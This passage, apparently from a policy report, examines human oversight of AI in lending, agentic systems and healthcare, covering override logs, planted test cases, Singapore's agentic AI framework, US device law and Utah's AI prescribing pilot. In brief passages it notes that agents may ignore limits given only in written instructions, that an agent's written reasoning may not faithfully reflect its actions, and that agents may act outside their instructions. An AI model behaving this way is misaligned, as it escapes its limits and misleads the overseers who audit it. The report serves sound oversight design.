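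The power to stop the system is different from the power to overturn one output. An officer who finds three wrong refusals with the same cause in one morning has reason to think there are many more in files she won't see. The EDPS suggests that operators have "stop-the-line" authority to pause the whole system when they suspect such a fault, without risk of reprisal. The lender could also have refusals pause automatically after, for example, five confirmed errors of the same kind in a day, so that a pause doesn't depend on someone being willing to order it.

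For each reviewed case, the lender should record the AI's version and recommendation, the officer's decision, any reason she gives and the time she took. The ICO guidance calls for a log of overridden decisions with the reasons. Also asking for a short reason in a random share of cases where the officer agrees with the AI would keep the need to give reasons from discouraging overrides, and would show whether officers read the files.

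Someone must then use the log. If it shows that officers keep overturning refusals of self-employed applicants, the lender should find out why and correct the tool, or stop using it for that group. After a serious failure, the EDPS recommends looking for the underlying cause rather than a scapegoat.

### A fallback that works without the AI

A stop button is of little use if the organisation can't function without the AI. An organisation that cuts review hours to be more efficient has less capacity when the tool fails. Suppose an officer needs 20 minutes to assess a loan application from scratch. A lender with 1,000 review hours a month could handle 3,000 applications without the AI, or 30% of its usual volume. If it had limited review to the high-risk tier and kept only 200 hours, it could handle 600.

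The fallback plan therefore needs an order of priority. The lender might start with buyers who would lose a house if they missed a deadline, and tell everyone else how long they will wait. The plan should also say where extra staff will come from, and who decides that the AI is safe to switch back on.

Staff also need to keep their skills. The EDPS suggests periodically testing how operators decide without the system. The lender could go further and send a random 2% of applications, or 200 a month, to officers who never see the AI's recommendation. At 20 minutes each, this would take about 67 hours a month. It would keep the officers in practice and let the lender regularly compare their decisions with the AI's.

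### How to measure whether review works

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) distinguishes checklists from empirical tests. A checklist takes little effort but doesn't show whether reviewers catch errors. Empirical tests do show this, but they take time and expertise, and the organisation may have to repeat them when the AI or the staff change. They also require a definition of an error, which is harder to agree on for fairness than for arithmetic. The lender might count any recommendation that departs from its written lending policy as an error, but this would miss any unfairness in the policy itself.

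The most direct test is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study that did this with AI-drafted messages to patients, where physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors. If the lender plants 100 errors over several months and its officers catch 60, the true hit rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The lender also needs to plant cases in which the AI is right. If officers wrongly overturn 20 of 400 such cases, the false-alarm rate is probably between 3% and 7%, which is enough to show that it exceeds the 2.5% limit.

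Planted cases have to look real, and the lender must remove them before anyone sends a letter or makes a payment because of one. They should also be rare, so that officers don't start checking more carefully than usual.

In blind double review, a second officer assesses a random sample of real cases without seeing the AI's recommendation or the first officer's decision, and a senior colleague settles any disagreements. The lender can also use this to estimate how often the AI is wrong, which it can't do with planted cases. But a sample of 500 cases would contain only about 20 AI errors, and if the first officer had caught 12 of them, her true hit rate could be anywhere from about 39% to 78%. The lender can therefore use planted errors to measure the hit rate and blind review to measure the other two numbers. Neither method will reveal a prejudice that all the lender's officers share.

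Override rates are easy to collect, but they don't show whether reviewers overturned the right recommendations. If 4% of the lender's 10,000 recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who overturned 4% at random would have the same override rate as one who overturned only the wrong ones, but would correct just 16 errors and introduce 384 new ones.

If officers very rarely disagree with the AI, it may be accurate, or they may be approving everything or afraid to disagree. The EDPS reports that Spanish police followed the risk assessments of VioGén, a system for domestic violence cases, 95% of the time. That could reflect either over-reliance or an accurate system.

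A very high override rate is also ambiguous. According to the EDPS, a system that needs frequent human intervention to work properly is deficient and should not be used until the organisation has dealt with the risks. It is sensible to suspect the system first, but the reviewers may be at fault. In the full-review example, officers override 7.2% of recommendations, and two thirds of those overrides are mistakes. Officers may also override the AI because they have information it lacks, such as a letter about a new job.

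Override rates are more useful for comparing officers or time periods. If the lender assigns cases at random and one officer overrides 1% while her colleagues override 7%, the lender should review her files and theirs. A sudden change after a software update is also worth investigating. Either way, the lender needs planted cases or blind review to find out who was right.

If these tests show that officers cause more harm than they prevent, the lender can review fewer cases, require officers to be more certain before they overturn a decision, or give them more time and better information. It can also drop the review where no law requires it and the AI performs well enough alone. But if the lender approved the tool only because it expected officers to catch the tool's mistakes, and they don't, it should stop using the tool until it has another safeguard.

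## Oversight of AI agents that act too fast for case-by-case review

The review methods that suit loan recommendations rely on nothing happening until a person acts on the AI's output. An AI agent can change a record, send a message or move money itself, then start the next step before anyone has read about the last one. A hospital or bank can still require a person to approve each action, but these approvals soon become the slowest part of the process.

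### Why agents strain the human gate

Suppose a hospital uses an agent to book 500 appointments a day, and the agent takes 12 actions for each one, such as reading the referral, searching the calendar, holding a slot and messaging the patient. If clerks spent 30 seconds approving each of the 6,000 actions, approvals would take 50 hours a day. The hospital would need nine clerks, each reviewing for six hours a day. If booking an appointment by hand takes five minutes, seven clerks working the same hours could book them all without the agent.

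Approving only the final booking would take about four hours a day, which one clerk could manage. But a mistake in any earlier step may already have affected the booking. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), warns that such mistakes can grow from step to step. For example, an agent may invent an inventory figure that causes later steps to order far too much. If each of the 12 steps is right 99% of the time and the errors are independent, about 11% of bookings will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹²). A clerk who sees only a name and a date can't tell which bookings those are.

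Agents can also finish long tasks far faster than people can check them. IMDA describes a Cyber Sierra agent that fills in security questionnaires for a financial institution in Hong Kong. The agent reduced the time needed from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. If checking the answers took even a tenth of the original time, it would take more than ten hours, over 40 times as long as the agent took to write them.

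### Alternatives to approving every action

An organisation can limit what an agent can do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes control over the data an agent may see from control over what it may do when it acts. For example, a booking agent might be able to read every clinic's calendar but change only one. IMDA advises building such limits into the surrounding software where possible, because an agent may not follow limits given only in its written instructions.

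Spending limits work in a similar way. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director authorises which employee records the agent may use, the caps on expenses and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. These limits should prevent a very large wrongful transfer, but they may not catch an employee's missing overtime, since the total would still be below the ceiling. A limit on each payment isn't enough alone, because 500 wrong payments of $900 would each fall below a $1,000 limit but cost $450,000 in total.

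Another option is to require approval only for actions that are irreversible or could do serious harm. Dayos, an automation company, sorted its internal IT requests by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles 60% of requests alone, including password resets. For another 30%, an engineer must approve the agent's proposed fix, and the agent is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%. This approach protects against the worst single actions but misses harm that builds up from many small ones. It may also leave a lot to review. With the same split, a company with 1,000 requests a day would still have 300 to approve, which would take 20 hours at four minutes each.

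An approval can also outlast the situation that justified it. In Tencent's coding assistant, a user's approval of a command can apply permanently within a project, so the command can run again without review. The software can request fresh approval if a later command looks suspicious, but someone has to decide what counts as suspicious.

Live monitoring by a supervisor who can halt the agent is most useful when a fault has an obvious pattern. The main problem is delay. An agent that wrongly cancels five appointments a second will cancel 600 in the two minutes a supervisor takes to work out what is happening. The hospital could set the agent to pause automatically after 20 cancellations in a minute and let the supervisor decide whether to restart it. Neither the supervisor nor the automatic pause would catch a single patient booked at the wrong clinic, because that booking looks like any other.

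Automated checks can examine every action as fast as the agent acts. In Cyber Sierra's system, a second language model judges whether each answer addresses the question and agrees with the evidence, and the software also calculates numerical scores. If the agent can't pass both checks within three attempts, the system stops it. But these checks can miss outdated evidence, because an answer can agree with an expired policy. Early versions of the agent sometimes relied on expired documents, so the developers organised the source documents to make the agent use only current ones.

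Staged release limits how many people a new agent can harm while its operators are still learning how it behaves. Singapore's Government Technology Agency first gave coding agents only to its own staff, for low-risk systems and without connections to external tool servers. It is now extending them to other agencies and plans to include contractors later. A pilot is likely to reveal common faults but will often miss rare ones. If an agent makes a dangerous mistake in one booking out of 10,000, a pilot of 1,000 bookings has about a 90% chance of finding no such mistakes.

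Audits after the fact can uncover patterns, such as longer waits for patients who need an interpreter, but only after harm has occurred. Dayos audits a sample of its agent's unsupervised work biweekly, which is reasonable for password resets because staff can reverse any mistake. IMDA warns that an agent's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what it did, so auditors need a record of its actions.

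### Singapore's framework for agentic AI

Singapore's framework combines all these methods. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's digital ministry (MDDI), calls it the world's first comprehensive guide for businesses to deploying agents responsibly. IMDA published it in January 2026 and expanded it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

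The framework has four parts: assess and limit the risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, apply technical controls, and help users act responsibly. In the risk assessment, IMDA considers separately how serious a mistake would be and how likely it is. A mistake is worse if the agent can change records as well as read them, or if its actions are hard to undo. It is more likely if the agent plans its own steps or the task is complex. IMDA acknowledges that a fixed workflow may suit some tasks better than an agent.

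Each agent should have its own identity, tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent, and no more authority than the person it acts for. Without separate identities, a bank's log might record a payment but not which agent sent it or on whose behalf.

The framework recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, and gives four kinds of trigger:

- high-stakes actions, including final decisions in areas such as healthcare
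- irreversible actions, such as deleting data permanently or making payments
- unusual behaviour, such as opening a database outside the agent's normal work
- limits that users set for themselves, such as a maximum purchase price.

IMDA's advice on approvals is more practical than Australia's general guidance on human control. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For complex work, it may be better for a person to edit the agent's plan before it starts than to approve the work at the end. IMDA also suggests tracking how long reviewers take and how often they override the agent, since a low override rate may be a sign of rubber-stamping. Before deployment, organisations should test whether the agent requests approval when it should.

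Judged by the five suitability tests, the framework has good coverage and is fairly specific about methods. But it doesn't cap the number of approvals per reviewer or require organisations to set their own cap, and there is no penalty for ignoring it. In May 2026, Member of Parliament Sylvia Lim asked what would lead the government to make the framework enforceable in high-risk sectors. MDDI (2026) didn't specify this in its written answer, and said it would keep monitoring how each sector used agents.

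The ministry also said that organisations should not allow high-stakes or irreversible actions "to take place without human review". It is unclear whether Terminal 3's payroll meets that standard. IMDA classes payments as irreversible, but the director authorises the ceiling before the agent calculates any salaries. A bank with a similar agent would have to decide for itself whether approving the limits counts as reviewing the payments.

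The framework's banking example avoids this difficulty because the agents' output can wait for ordinary human review. At Bank of Singapore, a private bank owned by OCBC, agents read clients' tax and property documents and draft memos on the source of the clients' wealth. Staff check the work at critical points and give final approval.

### American work on agents

US agencies have so far concentrated on security. In February 2026, NIST (2026) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative and asked for comments on agent security and on how agents should identify themselves and prove their authority. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on identity and authorisation. According to the law firm Pillsbury, NIST also planned listening sessions for finance, healthcare and education, which may inform future guidance.

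*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. The agencies advise organisations to give agents only the access they need, build ways to stop them quickly, and verify that the controls work before restarting the agents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to deployers.

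A hospital that buys an agent also needs to know who must act when it goes wrong. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the issues that still need clarifying. American banks have a further gap because the April 2026 model-risk guidance excludes agents.

### Do limits set in advance count as human oversight?

Baum and Laux argue that setting limits in advance is a distinct form of human control, not just a substitute for reviewing cases. The overseer assesses whether the organisation has adequately restricted the decisions an agent can make, rather than whether a particular decision was acceptable. For example, a fraud manager who caps how long an agent may freeze a payment protects every customer, including those whose cases no one reviews.

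The objection is that no person is then responsible for the individual patient or borrower. Suppose a lender, where the law allows it, lets an agent refuse small loans within set limits. The agent refuses a nurse who has just returned from a year of unpaid leave because her data suggest that she has no steady income. The manager who set the limits doesn't know about her, and her file never reaches a loan officer who might have understood her situation.

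Baum and Laux accept that limits apply to the process rather than to individual decisions. They require an overseer who can monitor the agent and revise its limits, so a spending cap that a manager set last year and forgot would not meet their requirement.

Defenders could add that hospitals already rely on decisions made in advance. For example, a doctor may sign a standing order that lets nurses give flu vaccines without a separate prescription for each patient. The nurse still meets each patient and can stop if one mentions an allergy, whereas an AI agent may leave nobody able to catch a problem in an individual case.

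The objection is strongest for unusual cases. A manager can fairly be held responsible for a foreseeable group of bad refusals, such as refusals of applicants returning from leave, because she could have looked for them, but she can't reconsider a single application she has never heard of. In that case, the borrower must be able to reach someone with the authority to change the decision before the harm becomes permanent. How quickly that person must respond depends on what the agent does.

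### An agent that books hospital appointments

At the heart clinic, an agent might use each patient's urgency ranking to find a slot and rearrange other bookings to make room. IMDA gives meeting schedules as an example of something an agent can easily correct, but warns that wrong medical appointments may affect patients' health. If the agent books a patient in six weeks instead of six days, a clerk can fix the mistake in seconds, but the patient could have a heart attack before anyone notices it.

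The hospital could forbid the agent from booking an urgent patient more than 14 days ahead or postponing anyone twice. These limits would protect patients the clinic had ranked correctly, but not the two urgent patients a week whom the ranking tool puts in the routine queue, because the agent would treat them as routine too. The hospital would also miss a patient who tells the agent in a reply that her chest pain now comes on at rest, unless it had arranged for a nurse to see such replies.

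But the clinic doesn't need decisions at the agent's speed. Of its 400 referrals a week, 40 are urgent, and the agent might also propose postponing 30 existing appointments. A nurse who spends three minutes on each of these 70 cases needs three and a half hours a week, and most of the cases can wait until the afternoon. She would also need to check a sample of the routine referrals. Since the hospital can have a person decide for many of the patients at greatest risk, it has little excuse for relying on limits alone.

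### An agent that freezes suspicious bank payments

An AI agent that blocks fraud may have only seconds to act. If it needed approval before each freeze, much of the stolen money would be gone before an analyst reviewed the case. The bank therefore has to set limits in advance, including, as The Asian Banker explains, the conditions under which an agent must stop, seek approval or escalate. For example, the bank might let the agent freeze single payments but not whole accounts, and pause it if freezes reach three times their usual number.

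Suppose the agent freezes 1,000 payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. It stays within its limits, but 800 customers have a legitimate payment frozen. One of them may lose a house because her deposit didn't arrive, and next month's audit would come too late to prevent that.

The bank could have analysts review freezes afterwards, with each freeze expiring after four hours unless an analyst extends it. The agent could then act at once, but nobody would wait longer than four hours without a human decision. Reviewing all 1,000 daily freezes at three minutes each would take 50 hours, or nine analysts working six hours each. If the bank had only four analysts, they could check 480 cases, and the other 520 freezes would expire without review. If fraud were as common among those 520 as among all the freezes, 104 fraudulent payments would go through. Asking customers to confirm their payments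 would reduce the workload, but a customer deceived by a fraudster would probably confirm too.

IMDA recommends denying an agent's action by default when no supervisor is available. This is sensible for deleting a database, but less helpful for booking appointments or freezing bank accounts. Denying a booking leaves a patient without an appointment, and denying a freeze may let a thief take a customer's savings. The hospital and the bank each have to decide beforehand whether it is worse to block a correct action or allow a wrong one. The manager who makes that decision is responsible for it, even if she never meets the patient or customer harmed by it.

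## Healthcare: binding rules and what voluntary frameworks add

Hospital managers have less freedom to set limits for AI agents than managers in most other businesses, because binding law already covers much of the AI that clinicians use. But that law mostly governs the product, the patient's data and the conduct of individual clinicians. Hospitals still largely decide how much time staff get to check an AI's output, and whether to measure how many errors staff catch.

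### Medical-device law in four jurisdictions

In the US, the EU, the UK and Australia, software is generally a medical device if its developer intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis or treatment. The developer has to show that the software is safe and works as claimed. The scan tool that marks possible tumours is a medical device in all four places. The rules differ more for software that advises a clinician but doesn't itself analyse an image.

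| | Who oversees devices | Software that advises clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| US | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Not a device if it meets four criteria, one of which is that the clinician can independently review the basis of its advice |
| EU | National authorities, with private inspectors called notified bodies | Usually needs a notified body's assessment, even if a doctor checks every output |
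| UK | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency | Often in the lowest risk class, in which developers assess their own products and register them |
| Australia | Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA) | Exempt from registration if it only supports a professional's decision, doesn't analyse images or device signals, and doesn't replace clinical judgement |

Developers covered by the Australian exemption must still meet basic safety principles and report adverse events. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed relaxing its classification of software.

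These rules bind developers much more than hospitals. In England, unusually, a mandatory NHS standard requires organisations that introduce health software to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log and write a safety case. A hospital could meet the standard without measuring how often its staff catch the software's errors, but an inspector would at least find a named safety officer and a record of possible hazards.

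A device can fail after a regulator has authorised it. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a 2026 study in which companies had recalled 43 (4.8%) of 903 FDA-authorised AI devices. In another study, 44.9% of approved radiology AI devices had received software updates, so a hospital may be using a different version from the one it tested. Of 266 reports about machine-learning devices, 16% described actual harm. These figures do not measure how often AI devices harm patients, because nobody counts how many times clinicians use them without filing a report.

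### When decision-support software escapes American device law

Congress removed some decision-support software from the FDA's control in the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency reads that law. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and replaced one issued only 23 days earlier. It is guidance and doesn't bind anyone, but the four criteria it interprets are in the statute. To escape device law, software must meet all of them:

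1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional, and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

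Software that uses a patient's age and test results to list suitable cholesterol drugs for a doctor can meet all four. Software that drafts a report from a radiologist's written findings may also avoid device rules, but not if it analyses the image itself. Software that gives recommendations directly to patients is a device.

Under the January revision, the FDA also doesn't intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, describe the changes as more than minor and note that, unusually, the agency made them without asking for public comment. The FDA's commissioner presented the changes as a way to cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation.

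Under the fourth criterion, software falls outside the regulated category only if clinicians can independently review its advice. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, on which patients, and with what results. The software should also point out missing or unexpected data for the individual patient. The agency doesn't accept that clinicians can review advice independently when a decision is critical and urgent, because they are unlikely to have enough time. It also cites automation bias, which can lead clinicians both to follow wrong advice and to miss problems that the software didn't raise.

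The FDA does not plan to enforce device rules against certain software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking and blood tests. The same software remains a regulated device if it predicts heart trouble within the next 24 hours. This distinction will be hard to apply. According to the National Law Review, the FDA might consider many healthcare settings "time-critical", so tools developed for those settings still have a higher risk of being regulated as devices.

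The heart clinic's referral tool would be a difficult case in the US. Referral letters are medical information, so the tool could meet the first criterion as long as it doesn't read the attached heart traces. But it separates patients who need an appointment within days from those who can wait weeks, which is less urgent than a 24-hour prediction and more urgent than a lifetime risk score. Its status would also depend mainly on its developer's intent. If the developer designed it for a nurse who reads every letter, and the hospital later told her to read only those the tool marked urgent, the tool might well remain outside device law even without that safeguard.

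The main weakness of the American test is that it concerns whether a clinician *can* review the advice. In trials, people given explanations often followed wrong advice anyway, and a doctor may not have enough time to check a recommendation. The FDA acknowledges that developers may need usability testing in some cases, but a developer that believes its product meets the four criteria generally doesn't need to apply to the agency.

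The exemption is easier to defend for software that matches a patient to a published guideline. Doctors have always used textbooks that no regulator approved, and they can look up the guideline themselves. The FDA's resources are also limited. Palmieri, Robertson and Cohen (2026), in *New Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, point out that the agency concentrates on automated AI with no physician in the loop and would need a much larger budget to cover all AI in healthcare. These arguments are weaker for a model that combines hundreds of data points in a way no doctor can retrace. A plain-language summary of such a model tells the doctor how well it works on average but may not help her see when it is wrong about a particular patient.

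### Privacy, professional duties and denials of care

Software that isn't regulated as a medical device still has to comply with other rules. American hospitals must protect patient records under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). If an outside company's AI handles identifiable records, the hospital generally needs a contract that requires the company to protect them. A nurse who pastes a patient's history into a public chatbot without such a contract has probably put the hospital in breach of HIPAA. With such a contract, the hospital complies even if the chatbot's answer is wrong.

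Clinicians' professional duties cover their use of AI output. A doctor who relies on bad advice from software can face a negligence claim and lose her licence, just as if the advice had come from a colleague. The Australian Health Practitioner Regulation Agency (Ahpra) and the national boards that license clinicians said in 2024 that practitioners remain responsible for safe care whatever technology they use, and must apply human judgement to any AI output. These duties apply even when a regulator has approved the tool.

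These duties give clinicians a strong reason to check the AI's output, but clinicians don't control the appointment schedule or choose the software. They can end up in the "moral crumple zone", blamed for the failures of a system that left them no time to check. Palmieri and colleagues suggest that an American doctor could use published guidance on hospital AI governance to argue that the hospital was responsible.

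The clearest legal requirements for human review apply to insurers. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, prohibits health insurers from letting AI deny, delay or modify care based on medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified professional may make that decision, and they must consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. A doctor who signed denials without opening the files, as former Cigna doctors described, would not comply. Arizona, Maryland and Texas have since passed similar laws.

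SB 1120 sets no minimum review time, but considering a patient's history takes time. If each review took ten minutes, an insurer that denied 300,000 claims in two months would need 50,000 hours of review, or more than 200 doctors each spending 120 hours a month on it. An insurance regulator could compare this estimate with the number of doctors the insurer employs.

Medicare Advantage plans are private insurance plans through which many older and disabled Americans receive Medicare benefits. Since 2024, a federal rule has required these plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances and to have a professional with relevant expertise review a denial before issuing it. The federal Medicare agency explained in February 2024 that plans may use software to assist with these decisions, but can't end a patient's nursing care just because an algorithm predicted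 that she would have recovered by now.

California's law restricts AI only when it decides against the patient, so software may still approve a claim alone. This is a sensible use of scarce doctors, since a wrong denial can leave someone untreated, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. But state insurance laws leave a large gap, because federal law generally prevents them from covering employers that pay for their workers' healthcare directly instead of buying insurance.

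### What device law leaves to voluntary governance

Much of the AI that hospital staff use every day has no regulator checking whether it works.

**Note-taking tools** listen to a consultation and draft the clinical record. In the US, a tool that only does this is generally not a medical device. But Australia's TGA treats a note-taking tool as a device if it suggests a diagnosis or treatment that the clinician didn't mention, and under NHS England's 2025 guidance, tools that use generative AI to summarise consultations are likely to be devices. Even a purely administrative tool can injure someone. If it writes "no allergy to penicillin" for a patient who said she was allergic, another doctor may prescribe penicillin months later.

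General chatbots usually fall outside medical device rules because their developers don't market them for medical purposes. If a junior doctor asks one about a drug dose, the developer can truthfully say it never intended that use. The hospital has to decide whether to forbid the practice, ignore it or provide a safer tool. A ban costs little but is hard to enforce on personal phones.

**Scheduling software** affects patients by deciding who waits. The heart clinic's booking agent does this without ever making a diagnosis.

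A **triage tool** that reads scans is a medical device, but one that sorts letters or messages may not be, depending on the country, how urgent the decisions are and what the developer intended it to do.

Privacy, negligence and discrimination law apply to all four, but mostly after something has gone wrong. Nobody outside the hospital has to approve a note-taking tool's error rate before the hospital introduces it, so voluntary guidance matters most for these tools.

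### The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance

The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, wrote its 2025 guidance, *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies. The guidance covers clinical, administrative and operational AI, including note-taking, scheduling and prior authorisation (insurers' advance approval of care). Its seven elements are governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, confidential reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and training.

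None of the seven elements is about human review. The Joint Commission and CHAI warn in the introduction that overreliance could diminish human judgement. They mention the importance of keeping people in the decision-making process once more, when they explain why safety events should be reported. A hospital could follow all seven elements without deciding who checks the AI's output, for how long, or with what power to overrule it.

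The guidance is more useful on the software's performance. It advises hospitals to ask vendors how they tested a tool, to test it on local data, and to check more often on tools that influence clinical decisions than on administrative ones. It also recommends submitting anonymised reports of AI-related incidents to an independent body so that other hospitals can learn from them. It says patients should hear about AI that directly affects their care "when appropriate", which leaves much to interpretation. Palmieri and colleagues observe that doctors don't normally ask for consent to use one scalpel over another, and wonder whether every radiology report would need a disclaimer.

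CHAI followed up on 27 May 2026 with eight playbooks for putting the guidance into practice. CHAI (2026) reports that more than 150 health AI leaders contributed. The playbooks include advice on escalation and on clinicians' power to override AI, and the accompanying tools include human review in risk assessment.

CHAI's *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026), a presentation for small non-profit clinics, describes a tool that rates a use of AI as low, medium or high risk on 11 patient-safety factors. On the human-in-the-loop factor, a use is low-risk if a relevant expert always reviews the output before anyone acts on it, medium-risk if review is optional, and high-risk if no provider reviews it first. Other factors include the consequences of failure and the time available to intervene if an output is wrong.

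This is a practical way to compare tools, but under the human-in-the-loop factor, having a reviewer lowers the risk rating regardless of how well she performs. An insurer whose doctors approved every denial in about a second would probably have rated itself low-risk on this factor. CHAI could fix this by requiring at least a medium risk rating unless the organisation has measured how many errors its reviewers catch.

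The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June 2026, days after CHAI released the playbooks. According to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*, the certification covers governance, data management, reduction of risk and bias, monitoring of safety and performance, and transparency and training. It applies to organisations, not individual AI products. A Joint Commission executive told Healthcare Dive that applicants need some kind of register of their AI products and have to track changes to those products.

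### World Health Organization and Australian guidance

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its main guidance on AI for health in 2021. The first of its six principles is to protect human autonomy, which means people should remain in control of healthcare systems and medical decisions. The WHO also proposed a "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians help evaluate an AI system during development and use, and the organisations responsible set up points of human supervision before and after the algorithm runs. This is broader than having a doctor approve each output, because it includes people who can notice patterns across many patients.

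In 2024 the WHO added guidance on large models that can work with text, images and other data, including more than 40 recommendations for governments, developers and healthcare providers. The WHO warned about automation bias and recommended that governments assign an agency to assess such models for health uses. It has no power to enforce these recommendations, and the guidance includes little about how many reviewers a hospital should hire. It is more useful to a health ministry writing its own rules.

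Australian clinical guidance is aimed at the person using the tool. In 2025 the Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care, a national government agency, published a guide saying that clinicians should understand an AI tool's purpose and supporting evidence before using it, check its output during use, and watch for problems afterwards. Ahpra's guidance is similar, and it makes practitioners responsible for checking that notes taken with AI are accurate.

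That instruction is clear, but following it takes time. A family doctor who sees 25 patients a day and spends two minutes checking each note needs 50 minutes a day for checking. If the practice bought the tool so that she could see five more patients, she may not have time for the checks Ahpra expects. Although Ahpra can discipline her for an inaccurate note, it can't make the practice book fewer patients for her.

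### Utah's AI acne prescriptions

None of this voluntary guidance sets a number for human review. An American state has done so in a binding agreement with a company. In October 2026, Utah approved a pilot in which AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions, choosing from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of physician review:

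| Patients | What the physician does | Kind of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect | In the loop |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews decisions afterwards | After the fact |
| 501 onwards | Checks a weekly sample | After the fact, for some patients |

Utah reached this point gradually. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* covers an earlier pilot in which AI renews existing prescriptions. A physician verifies the first 250 renewals in each drug class, and reviewers then sample about 10% at random, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. In April 2026, Utah signed another staged agreement for a limited set of psychiatric renewals, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* (2026). Renewals rely on a doctor's earlier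 diagnosis, whereas Nolla's AI treats patients who don't yet have a doctor's prescription.

The legal basis is the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), under which the state relaxes certain rules for 12 months without endorsing the product. All other laws still apply, and patients who are physically harmed can still seek remedies under them. Utah can't waive federal law, so the FDA's position that software advising patients directly is a device still matters. Quarles' *Utah Authorizes AI-Based Prescription Renewals* explains that the arrangement would be difficult to copy elsewhere because most states' laws assume that a licensed human prescribes.

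Each reduction in review should depend on what the evidence shows, but a patient count measures only how much evidence the company has collected. If physicians find no errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the state can be 95% confident only that the true error rate is below about 3%. After 500 prescriptions without an error, the limit is about 0.6%. If the physicians notice only 60% of errors, these limits rise to about 5% and 1%. An error rate of 3% may be tolerable if the typical mistake is a cream that is slightly too weak, but not if it is giving a pregnant patient a retinoid, a type of acne drug that doctors generally avoid in pregnancy.

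Before physicians stop approving prescriptions in advance, the company should therefore have more evidence than a record of them agreeing with the AI. A second physician could prescribe for the same 100 patients without seeing the AI's choices. The company could also add test cases, such as a patient who mentions pregnancy only at the end of the questionnaire, or one whose rash isn't acne. The AI would pass if it refused to treat them and referred them to a doctor. Once advance approval ends, a wrong prescription can reach a patient, so the company also needs to show that physicians review decisions quickly enough to warn her before it does much harm.

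The change to weekly samples should depend on evidence about patient outcomes. Acne treatments commonly take two or three months to work, so a popular service could reach its 500th patient before it knows whether the first hundred got better. Averages may also hide a problem in one group. If 50 of the first 500 patients have dark skin and the physicians find no errors among them, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 6%.

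Rare harms are even harder to rule out. If one patient in 2,000 has a serious reaction that a doctor would have foreseen, there is a 78% chance that it won't happen to any of the first 500. Weekly sampling would also be slow to find a new fault. Suppose the service treats 200 patients a week, physicians check 20 of them, and a software update raises the error rate to 1%. Each weekly sample would have only an 18% chance of including an error, so finding one would take more than five weeks on average. Returning to full review after every significant update would be safer.

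Critics had already questioned Utah's approach when it covered only renewals. Bressman (2026), in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah*, acknowledged that autonomous refills might seem a modest step but urged caution and called the state's method a flawed regulatory playbook. But the acne pilot has a good deal in its favour. Skin creams are among the less dangerous treatments a doctor can prescribe, and patients who can't afford a dermatologist may otherwise get no treatment. Publicly known stages also give outsiders something definite to criticise, unlike a hospital's promise of "appropriate" oversight.

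### The five suitability tests

The table applies the five tests to the three sets of voluntary health guidance, judging them mainly on human review.

| Test | Joint Commission and CHAI | WHO | Australian clinical guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Pass | Partial | Partial |
| Specificity | Fail | Fail | Partial |
| Verifiability | Partial | Fail | Partial |
| Consequence | Partial | Fail | Pass for clinicians, fail for hospitals |
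| Fit with binding duties | Partial | Partial | Pass |

The Joint Commission and CHAI guidance covers the note-taking and scheduling tools that device law leaves out, which is its most valuable contribution. WHO guidance is broad, but much of it is written for governments and developers. The Australian guides cover what clinicians do with AI, so they are less useful for a booking system that no clinician operates.

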